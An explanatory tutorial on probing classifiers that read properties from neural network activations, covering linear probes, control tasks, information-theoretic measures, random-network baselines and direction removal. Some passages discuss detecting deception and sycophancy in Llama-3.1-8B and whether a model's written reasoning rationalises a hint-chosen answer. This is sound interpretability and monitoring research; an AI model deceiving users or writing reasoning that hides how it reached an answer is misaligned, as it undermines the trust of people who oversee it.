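Even when a hint in the prompt clearly changes the answer, there are several possible explanations of what happened inside the model. The model may have selected the hinted answer at the start and then written an argument for it. The hint may have made one argument slightly more likely at each step, without the model selecting an answer in advance. Or the model may have worked out the question properly and used the hint only to choose between two close options. All three could produce the same answers and written reasoning. To distinguish them, a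 researcher would need to check whether the hinted answer was already present in the activations before the model began to write.

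## How a probe reads a model's internal activations

Suppose a prompt contains a hint towards option C, and a model writes a page of reasoning before answering "C". To find out whether the activations already pointed to C before the reasoning began, a researcher can train a probe. The procedure is much the same for any property:

1. Choose a property and define its labels. Here the label is 1 if the model's final answer is C and 0 if it is anything else.
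2. Collect inputs with both labels, for example 1,000 prompts that led to C and 1,000 that led to another answer. Every prompt should contain the hint, or the probe could score well just by detecting it.
3. Run the model on each prompt and save the activation at one layer and one token position, such as layer 16 at the last token of the prompt.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the activation, using 1,600 of the 2,000 examples. The model's own weights do not change.
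5. Test the classifier on the other 400. Guessing would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 85% would mean that the activation already contained information about the answer.

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes the model as f, its activation at layer l for input x as f_l(x), and the probe as a function g that maps f_l(x) to a predicted property. The accuracy of g depends on the model, the model's training data, the probe and the labelled examples, so it does not measure the model alone.

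Training a probe requires running the model only once per example, because the activations can be stored and reused. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) could run about 100 images per second through an image network, but train on saved activations at 6,000 per second. Once trained, a linear probe needs one run of the model and one weighted sum for each new input, which is far less computation than LIME needs.

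Much of the work of training a probe goes into constructing the examples. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for deception on Llama-3.1-8B using pairs of conversations. The instructions describe the assistant as honest in one conversation and deceptive in the other, but the reply in both is the same unfinished fact, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probe gets activations only from the reply, which is 7 of the 56 tokens in that example. If it also got activations from the instructions, it could succeed by detecting the word "deceptive".

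### Two ways to find a direction

Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in the activation h by a weight and add up the results, which we can write as w · h. Logistic regression turns this sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is the label, 1 or 0. The first part is large when the probe gives a low probability to the right label. The second part penalises large weights. It matters because activations are so long. With 1,600 training examples and 2,560 numbers per activation, as in Gemma, a linear probe with no penalty can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. Only the held-out examples show whether it has found anything.

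The other common method needs no training. It subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from the average of the positive ones:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

The probe scores a new activation h as θ · h. A natural threshold is the score of the midpoint between the two averages, θ · (μ₊ + μ₋) / 2.

The arithmetic is the same for activations with two numbers as for those with thousands. In a two-number example, true statements have a mean activation of (2.5, 0.5) and false ones (0.5, 0.5). The direction is their difference, θ = (2, 0), and the midpoint is (1.5, 0.5), so the threshold is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 3. A new statement with the activation (2.2, 0.9) scores 2 × 2.2 + 0 × 0.9 = 4.4, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies it as true. The 0.9 doesn't affect the score because the two means have the same second number.

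The means don't show how the examples are spread around them. The four statements below have these means, but the difference-of-means probe misclassifies two of them.

| Statement | Activation | Difference-of-means score (true if above 3) | First number minus second (true if above 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about a city | (1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| True, about an animal | (4, 2) | 8 | 2 |
| False, about a city | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 |
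| False, about an animal | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| New statement | (2.2, 0.9) | 4.4 | 1.3 |

Being true adds (2, 0) to the activation, and being about an animal adds (3, 3). The topic therefore changes the difference-of-means score by 6, while truth changes it by only 4. Logistic regression can find weights in the direction (1, −1), so that the topic doesn't affect the score. With w = (4, −4) and b = −4, the new statement gets w · h + b = 1.2, which corresponds to a 77% probability that it is true.

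The direction that a property adds to the activation can differ from the best direction for detecting it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) draws this distinction in general, calling the first a representation vector and the second a probe vector. In practice, neither logistic regression nor the difference of means is always best for detection. On new kinds of data, Bajwa and Poesio detected two behaviours best with logistic regression and a third best with the difference of means.

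### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Researchers usually train a probe at every layer and keep the best one. They have to choose it without using the test examples, because the highest of many test scores would be partly luck. Bajwa and Poesio used cross-validation, which splits the training examples into five parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four. The best of Llama's 32 layers was layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and layer 20 for whether a conversation has high stakes. The choice among layers 11 to 20 hardly mattered for deception, because the AUROC was at least 0.996 at each of them.

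Probes often work best on a model's middle layers. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found this pattern across studies of sentiment, political perspective, truthfulness and other properties, and they consider the reason an open problem.

The token position depends on where the information could be. Because attention only moves information forward, a probe at "capital" in the Dallas prompt cannot detect Texas, which the model can work out only from a later word. When a property belongs to a whole passage, the researcher has to combine, or pool, several tokens. There are three common ways:

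- Last-token pooling uses only the final activation.
- Mean pooling scores every token and averages the scores.
- Attention pooling learns a weight for each token, aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ), and applies the probe to the weighted average Σ aₜhₜ. Training chooses the vector q together with the probe.

The best pooling method depends on how the evidence is spread through the text. In real conversations, mean pooling with logistic regression detected high stakes with an AUROC of 0.774, while the two last-token probes reached 0.69. For sycophancy, the last-token probes did best and the mean-pooled probes did worst. In replies such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", only the last word or so separates sycophancy from honesty. Averaging over the whole sentence dilutes that signal.

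### Layers of an image model

Alain and Bengio proposed linear probes as thermometers that a researcher could insert at every layer of a network. One of the networks they tested was ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained a separate probe at each of 17 points in the network to predict a photograph's class. The probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 94% after the first block of layers, 77% about halfway through and 31% after the last block.

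Some of this improvement may come from shortening the activations by reducing each channel (a grid of numbers covering the whole image) to a single number. Later layers have more channels, so their probes received more numbers. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all had 1,024 channels.

Later layers cannot add information about the photograph, because each layer computes its output only from the layer before. They do better because they change the form of the information. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the bytes in the image file. The printout contains at least as much information, but nobody could quickly recognise the lion from it. A linear probe measures how much of the information is in a form that a weighted sum can use.

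Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a fault that didn't show in a network's final accuracy. They built a 128-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, with a shortcut around the first half. It trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first 64 layers.

In one of their experiments, the probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at later layers, even though the small digit-recognition network was untrained. A probe can therefore score well on a network that has learned nothing, so its score needs a baseline for comparison.

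### Syntax trees in BERT

Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* introduces a probe for whole syntax trees, using the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one without food. Linguists show this with a tree that links each word to the words it depends on. In the tree, "chef" is next to "was", while "store" is several links away.

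Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between activations match distances in the tree. Their probe is a matrix B, which gives words i and j the squared distance

d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

They trained B on sentences that people had parsed by hand, so that d² would be as close as possible to the number of links between the two words in the parse. For each new sentence, they connected all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance, then counted how many of the true links this recovered.

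| What the probe worked on | True links recovered |
|---|---|
| Word vectors with no information about context | 26.8% |
| Nothing (each word simply linked to the next) | 48.9% |
| The same word vectors after an untrained network | 59.8% |
| ELMo, an older language model, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained network is the most useful comparison because it mixes information between words, as ELMo does, but has learned nothing about language. BERT's lead of almost 23 points over this network is better evidence of what BERT has learned than its 82.5% score alone.

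The probe also needed only a small part of the activation. BERT-large has 1,024 numbers per token, but the probe did not improve when B kept more than 64 or 128 dimensions. Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a deep network trained on the same activations would almost certainly recover more links. They chose a simple probe because it tests the more specific claim that one fixed way of measuring distance reproduces the trees of all sentences.

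### A board that depends on whose turn it is

The Othello experiments tested whether a model trained only on sequences forms any representation of what produced them. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between two of the player's own, so a disc can change colour many times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one token naming a square, and the training data included neither the rules nor the board. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that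 began with it from the training data.

Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each square of the board to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% error rate on an untrained network. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. They concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a linear form.

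In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained model but labelled each disc "mine" (the current player's) or "yours" (the opponent's) instead of black or white.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
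| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A small calculation shows why the labels matter. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. Suppose the activation contains both m and t.

| Disc | On black's turn (m, t) | On white's turn (m, t) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
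| White | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The black and white points have the same mean, so the difference-of-means direction is zero. Logistic regression also fails, because no straight line separates the two black points from the two white ones. The colour is the product m × t, and a weighted sum cannot multiply two inputs. A nonlinear probe can compute this product, which is why it succeeded with the original labels.

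The 75% accuracy fits this account. About 53% of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time.

The rules of Othello treat both colours alike, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. But black and white seem the obvious labels to a person looking at the board, and Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. If nobody had tried labelling discs as the player's or the opponent's, the low linear score for colour labels could have been mistaken for evidence of how the model stores the board, when it was partly a result of the labels chosen. They also found that linear probes could detect which discs a move had just flipped, a property that few people would have thought to look for.

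### Why most probes are linear

A more powerful probe can do more of the computation itself. With Othello, nonlinear probes detected the board even with the black and white labels, where linear probes failed. But a nonlinear probe could combine the owner of the disc with the player's turn to calculate a colour that the model may never have calculated. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the risk that a large probe may learn the task from its own training examples, and adds that large probes need more of those examples. Researchers can check for this with control tasks, which give the probe arbitrary labels to learn.

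Linear probes are also easier to train. Logistic regression is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. A low score is therefore less likely to be caused by poor training.

There is a further reason in the way transformers work. Each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activation, so information that a linear probe can read is also available to the next layer in a single step. And because the residual stream is a sum, a linear score divides exactly among the layers that contributed to it:

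w · hₖ = w · h₀ + w · F₁(h₀) + … + w · Fₖ(hₖ₋₁)

Unlike a nonlinear probe's score, a linear probe's score can be split into contributions from each part of the model. Nanda and colleagues used this property to trace the "empty" direction in the Othello model. They found that attention in the first layer supplied most of the information by copying the list of played squares to later positions.

Belinkov describes an argument that the most complex probe, rather than the simplest, gives the best estimate of how much information an activation contains. This is reasonable if the question is whether the information is there at all. It is less helpful for learning what form the information takes, because the whole prompt also contains it, in a sense, and a large enough probe could be another language model that extracts it.

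### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes work well on many properties, and the linear representation hypothesis offers an explanation: models represent concepts as directions in the latent space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple formal version, in which an activation is the sum of one vector for each concept present:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

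The four statements about cities and animals follow this pattern, with a starting point of (−1, −1), a vector (2, 0) for truth and a vector (3, 3) for animals.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong claim, that models represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that models represent some features this way. Their survey lists several exceptions, which refute the strong claim.

| Feature | Models | What researchers found |
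|---|---|---|
| Days of the week and months | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B | A circle |
| Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B | A spiral |
| Position of a token in a sequence | A recurrent network, an older design than the transformer | Concentric layers, like an onion |
| Which person runs which company | GPT-J, OLMo 7B | No linear relation between company and person |

The last exception may be related to the training data. The same two models did have a linear relation between countries and their capitals, and such relations tended to appear between things that the training text often mentioned together.

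A linear probe can still work on some exceptions to the hypothesis. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, no single direction can put them in order, because Sunday has to be next to both Saturday and Monday. But a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the others, so a linear probe with seven outputs could still name the day. An accurate linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the model has one consistent direction for the concept. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) also distinguishes linear separability from having a consistent direction. Classes can be linearly separable even if changing "two" to "three" moves the activation in a different direction for each image.

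The weak version, by contrast, is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the features in question. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. For example, an experiment can test the claim that "this eight-layer Othello model represents black and white linearly at layer 4, on random games". That claim is false, but the same claim about "mine and yours" is true.

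### A property, a place and a strength

A probe's result consists of a property, such as "the current player owns this disc", a place in the model, such as the last token at layer 6, and a strength. The strength can be either the probe's accuracy on held-out examples, which measures how well the property can be read at that place in general, or its score on one input, which measures how strongly that activation points towards the property.

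The researcher has to choose which property a probe looks for. Belinkov notes that this limits probing to properties people already expect to matter, and often to those with existing labelled datasets, many of which are only in English. An attribution method doesn't require choosing a property in advance, so it can highlight a word that nobody expected to matter.

A researcher can't tell from a probe's score alone which words of the prompt produced it. Suppose a probe for high-stakes conversations gives a long conversation a high score. The cause might be a mention of a failing dam, or only an urgent tone. With mean pooling, the researcher can see which tokens have high scores, but attention may have carried the information there from other tokens. One way to find the cause is to perturb the prompt and measure how the probe's score changes.

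A probe's score also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With the right equipment, somebody might work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, even though the pond doesn't use that information.

The same limits apply to the hint towards option C. Suppose a probe predicts the final answer with 85% accuracy from the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The activation then differs between prompts that will lead to C and prompts that won't. That difference could reflect an early choice of C. It could also reflect the difficulty of the question, if the model follows hints more often on hard questions, and the probe would be just as accurate.

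## Whether an accurate probe shows that the model holds the information

The word "blind" is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love". If a probe labels it correctly in both sentences, the model may have computed the part of speech, and the probe may only be reading it from the activation. But the activation also contains information about the word and its neighbours, so with enough labelled examples the probe could have learned the grammar itself. Or the probe may rely on something correlated with the label. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that only recognised words would still score well.

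*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post by a researcher who studied this problem, compares a probed model to a camera. A neural network can learn to classify a camera's photographs, but that doesn't show that the camera has learned to classify them.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For parts of speech, the procedure is as follows:

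1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 in the real task, drawing common tags more often. "Blind" might become a plural noun.
2. Relabel the data so that each word has its random tag in every sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

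No model could have learned the random tags in advance, so the probe has to memorise the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 sentences.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

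The large multilayer probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real tags, and its ability to memorise could easily account for that. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy and made it far more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, switches off random parts of it during training, but it did not reliably help. The linear probe also memorised a good deal.

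Selectivity can change how two sets of activations compare. On the real tags, a linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network. By themselves, these scores suggest that training added almost nothing. On the random tags, the probe scored about 65% on ELMo and 76% on the untrained network. This means word identity was harder to get from ELMo, so the probe must have relied more on other information to do equally well on the real tags.

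The probe was the same in both cases, so accuracy on random tags depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts to extract the property. It scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels always comes from the probe alone.

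A control task also needs to test for the specific shortcut that the data allow. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all activations at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model, so position alone cannot explain their success.

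### Counting the effort

A probe's accuracy shows how often it is right, but not how hard it was to train. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both together. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A good probe therefore shortens the message, but Bob also needs the probe to decode it.

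In the online version, Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe. She and Bob train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

where pᵢ comes from the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

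Suppose there are 100 labels, four possible tags and two blocks. The 10 labels in the first block take 2 bits each. If a probe trained on those gives each of the other 90 labels a probability of 0.9, they take 0.15 bits each and the total is about 34 bits. If another probe gives them only 0.5, they take one bit each and the total is 110 bits. With more examples, the second probe might become just as accurate, but its longer code would still show that the pattern was harder to learn.

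The variational version sends the probe's weights as well:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution α over the probe's possible weights, and training produces a new distribution, β. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe how β differs from α. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels yᵢ, given the activations hᵢ, for weights drawn from β. The first term is large for a complicated probe, even if the probe predicts every label correctly.

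Voita and Titov applied both versions to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. These are the results for the online version, using a probe with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
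| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, because they depend only on the word, while real tags can also depend on the sentence. Measured by code length, the random tags were still much harder to learn. At this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but their code length was not shorter in any of them. The variational version also removed unneeded units from the probe. At layer 1, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

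Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In a second set of experiments, a part-of-speech probe scored 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors. The online code was 192 kilobits for the trained version and 294 for the random one. The online and variational codes usually agreed. One exception was the task of deciding whether two phrases referred to the same thing, where the variational code at layer 2 was slightly shorter for the random version, while the online code was shorter for the trained one.

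### An activation cannot hold more than the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question whether probing can measure a model's knowledge at all. They define the information that an activation R provides about a property T as their mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and the researchers' best probe on BERT reduced the uncertainty to 0.23 bits.

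BERT's layers, like those of an image network, cannot add information by processing their input (the data-processing inequality), so the activations contain no more information about T than the sentence S does. Nor do they contain less, provided that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, because someone could then in principle work back to the sentence. It follows that

I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S)

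The proof also applies to an untrained network that gives every sentence different activations. So if "information" means mutual information, the amount of information about syntax in a model's activations is not evidence of what the model has learned.

On this definition, Pimentel and colleagues prefer the most accurate probe available and see no difference between reading a property from an activation and learning the task from it. They also object to selectivity because it penalises memorisation, which is a normal part of knowing a language. A lookup table with no trained weights would do very well on a control task.

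Instead of using control tasks, they compare BERT with word representations that ignore context, such as fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. In theory, BERT can't provide less information than these vectors, because its activations also identify the word. Yet on parts of speech, the estimates for BERT were higher in only five of 11 languages. In the other six, the probes had too little data to extract as much information from BERT as from fastText. On dependency labels, which describe how one word relates to another, the estimates for BERT were higher in every language, but by at most 12%.

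These impossible results suggest a reply, which Pimentel and colleagues partly accept: what matters is how easily a probe can extract the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise by limiting the observer to a set V of permitted probes:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

The first term on the right is the smallest average number of bits per label that any probe in V would need without the activation, and the second is the smallest average number with it. Under this definition, computation can create usable information. In the Othello example, the colour of a disc was the product of two numbers in the activation, one for its owner and one for whose turn it was. If all four combinations are equally common, an unrestricted probe can get one bit about the colour, but a linear probe gets none. A later layer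 that multiplied the two numbers would raise the linear probe's usable information to one bit without changing the mutual information.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) also takes the number of training examples into account. With very few examples, a probe trained on BERT's long activation vectors can fit accidental patterns and do worse than predicting from tag frequencies alone. With unlimited data and a flexible enough probe, the paper's measure equals mutual information.

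The reply is convincing when the goal is to explain models. The next layer of a transformer also has limited computing power, so it cannot use information that would take a much larger network to decode. But accepting the reply means there is no single answer to how much information an activation holds, because the answer depends on which probes the researcher allows and how many examples those probes get. A linear probe is also only a rough stand-in for the next layer, which can do nonlinear calculations too. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the field as still divided between minimal probes and the most expressive ones. Belinkov describes a compromise from a later paper by Pimentel's group, which reports accuracy over a range of probe complexities.

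Belinkov also cites work showing that control tasks and Pimentel and colleagues' comparisons are almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments. The two camps disagree more about how to interpret probing than about which baselines to run.

### Properties the model did not need

A probe can easily extract information that a model holds only by accident. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. Tense could not help with the past-tense pairs because it never varied. They then used a probe to detect the tense of new sentences, where guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the probe's accuracy on one of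 the network designs.

| Starting word vectors | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on past-tense pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on other text | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Random | 63.8% | 63.1% |

The probe identified tense almost equally well whether or not tense could help with the task. Most of its success came from word vectors that already contained information about tense before training on the task began. Memorising verbs cannot explain the result, because the researchers trained and tested the probe on different verbs.

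They sorted the sentences with an automatic rule that agreed with the existing tense labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. A second experiment avoided this problem by using artificial data. Each input was a pair of strings made of the letters a and b, and the task was to decide whether both began with the same letter. They then inserted a c at a random place in a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. The probe's accuracy fell when the network had a smaller hidden state, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant details when they have the capacity.

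None of these networks were transformers, and predicting text is a much broader task than comparing two sentences, so few properties of a text are completely useless to a language model. But much of what an activation contains is likely to be irrelevant to any particular answer. Testing whether a property is relevant requires changing the activation, as in amnesic probing, which removes the property and measures the effect on the output.

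### Findings in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks produce similar false findings.

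In one experiment, researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights. Some features of its activations had a statistically significant correlation with whether a review was positive, and a probe using the activations predicted this better than chance. The correlations would no longer be significant after the standard correction for multiple tests. That correction is not enough in other cases, because a probe can beat chance by a wide margin on a trained model and still do no better than it would on a random one.

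Attribution methods have the same weakness. The paper cites experiments in which saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered, still looked plausible after researchers randomised the network's weights. A map can look plausible because the image has a recognisable structure, whatever the network has learned.

The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on B randomised networks and calculate

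p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each. Probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted the sentiment of reviews far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. The third kind of probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. It reached an R² of about 0.45 on the model's word vectors, before any layer had processed them. With random layers, R² fell to about 0.38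 by the last layer, and the trained model's final layers scored clearly higher than 0.38.

The test measures what the trained layers add, so a layer can fail it and still encode the property. Much of the information about parts of speech, for example, is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers. On sentiment, BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a study with more than 1,000 sentences might have found it significant.

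The paper also suggests shuffling the labels, randomising only one block of layers, using a partly trained copy of the model, or rotating the activations at random. Random rotation would be useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match and get the same accuracy.

The researchers call the comparison with random networks a low bar. Several incompatible explanations may fit the same trained network equally well, so the researchers recommend reporting all of them, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of picking one.

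### Reconstructing activations from known features

A probe can be more accurate on a trained network than on a random one and still rely on a property that is correlated with the one being tested. *Conditional probing* (2021) deals with this by training two probes. The first gets a baseline, such as the identity of the word, with zeros in place of the activation. The second gets the same baseline and the activation. If the second probe is more accurate, the activation must add something to the baseline.

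Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of probing. Their encoding probe predicts the activation from a list of known features, using a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They measure the share of the variation in the activations that it cannot explain:

UV = (squared error of the predictions) / (total squared variation) = 1 − R²

They then remove one set of features, fit the regression again, and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. Suppose the unexplained variance is 0.60 when the features include both word identity and grammar. If it stays at 0.60 without grammar, grammar explains nothing that the words did not already explain, even if an ordinary probe can predict grammar accurately. If it rises to 0.65, grammar explains some variance that the words do not.

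In BERT, removing either the word features or the syntax features raised the unexplained variance, and the word features mattered more. Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT represents some syntax beyond what the words alone can explain. But their syntax features included each word's position and the length of the sentence. BERT gets position as part of its input, so position may account for some of the apparent contribution of syntax.

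The encoding probe also puts different properties on the same scale. On wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These figures are hard to compare because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes. The encoding probe showed that speech sounds explained more of the activations than speaker identity did. In a version of the model fine-tuned to identify speakers, speaker identity explained nearly everything in the top layers. An ordinary probe could still detect speech sounds there, although they contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction of the activations.

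A property can contribute a lot to an activation without being important to the model, since a small part of the activation may determine the output. The results also depend on which features the researchers include and in how much detail they describe them.

### Baselines for a credible study

The earlier probe for the hinted answer C was 85% accurate, but guessing is too weak a comparison. Three others would be more informative.

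| Baseline | How to run it | What a score near 85% would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Keep the trained model's answers as labels, but take the activations from copies with random weights | Training added little that this probe can detect |
| Text-only classifier | Predict the answer from the words of the prompt, without the activations | The probe may be using clues that are obvious in the text |
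| Control labels | Shuffle the labels among prompts that share a suspected shortcut, such as the same subject | The shortcut is enough to explain the result |

The researcher should treat the random networks the same way as the trained one. If they tried 32 layers of the trained network and kept the best, they should also use the best layer of each random network.

The text-only result depends on the classifier's strength. If simple word counts reach 84%, the activations have added little. A large network trained on the full prompts gives something closer to an upper bound than a baseline, and Belinkov notes that some studies use such a network as an upper bound. A tie with it would not be a reason to dismiss the probe, because the text contains all the information in the activations.

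Each score also needs an estimate of its uncertainty. With 400 test prompts, the 95% interval around 85% runs from about 81.5% to 88.5%, so a lead of two points over the text-only classifier could easily be due to chance. Training the probe adds more variation. When Voita and Titov changed only the random seed, the more accurate of ELMo's two upper layers switched from layer 1 (97.48% against 97.31%) to layer 2 (97.48% against 97.38%). Repeating the training with several seeds, or with control labels, takes little compute once the activations are saved.

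## Whether the model uses the information a probe finds

If the probe for the hinted answer C beats all its baselines, the activation at the end of the prompt contains information about the answer. The model may still not use that information.

An activation affects the output only through the weights of later layers, which respond to some directions but not others. In an activation with two numbers, for example, the logit for C might be three times the first number and unaffected by the second. If the second number is usually high when the first is, a probe can predict C from the second number alone. Information that an earlier layer has already used can also remain in the residual stream, with no further effect on the output, if no later layer removes it.

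In ordinary runs the two numbers rise and fall together, so probing cannot show which one the model uses. To find out, a researcher has to edit the activation so that one number changes and the other stays fixed.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example of information that a probe can find but the model doesn't use. Probes could estimate how deeply nested a bracket was, and their estimates had a correlation of about 0.67 with the true depth. Yet removing the directions that represented depth did not reduce the models' accuracy on the harder versions of the task.

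### Removing, adding and copying

To remove a direction from an activation h, a researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along it. If w is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (w · h)w

Afterwards, w · h′ is zero for every input, so a probe that uses w gives every input the same score. The four statements about cities and animals are an example of what can remain. The direction (1, −1) separated the true ones from the false ones.

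| Statement | Activation | After removing (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| True, about a city | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| True, about an animal | (4, 2) | (3, 3) |
| False, about a city | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| False, about an animal | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

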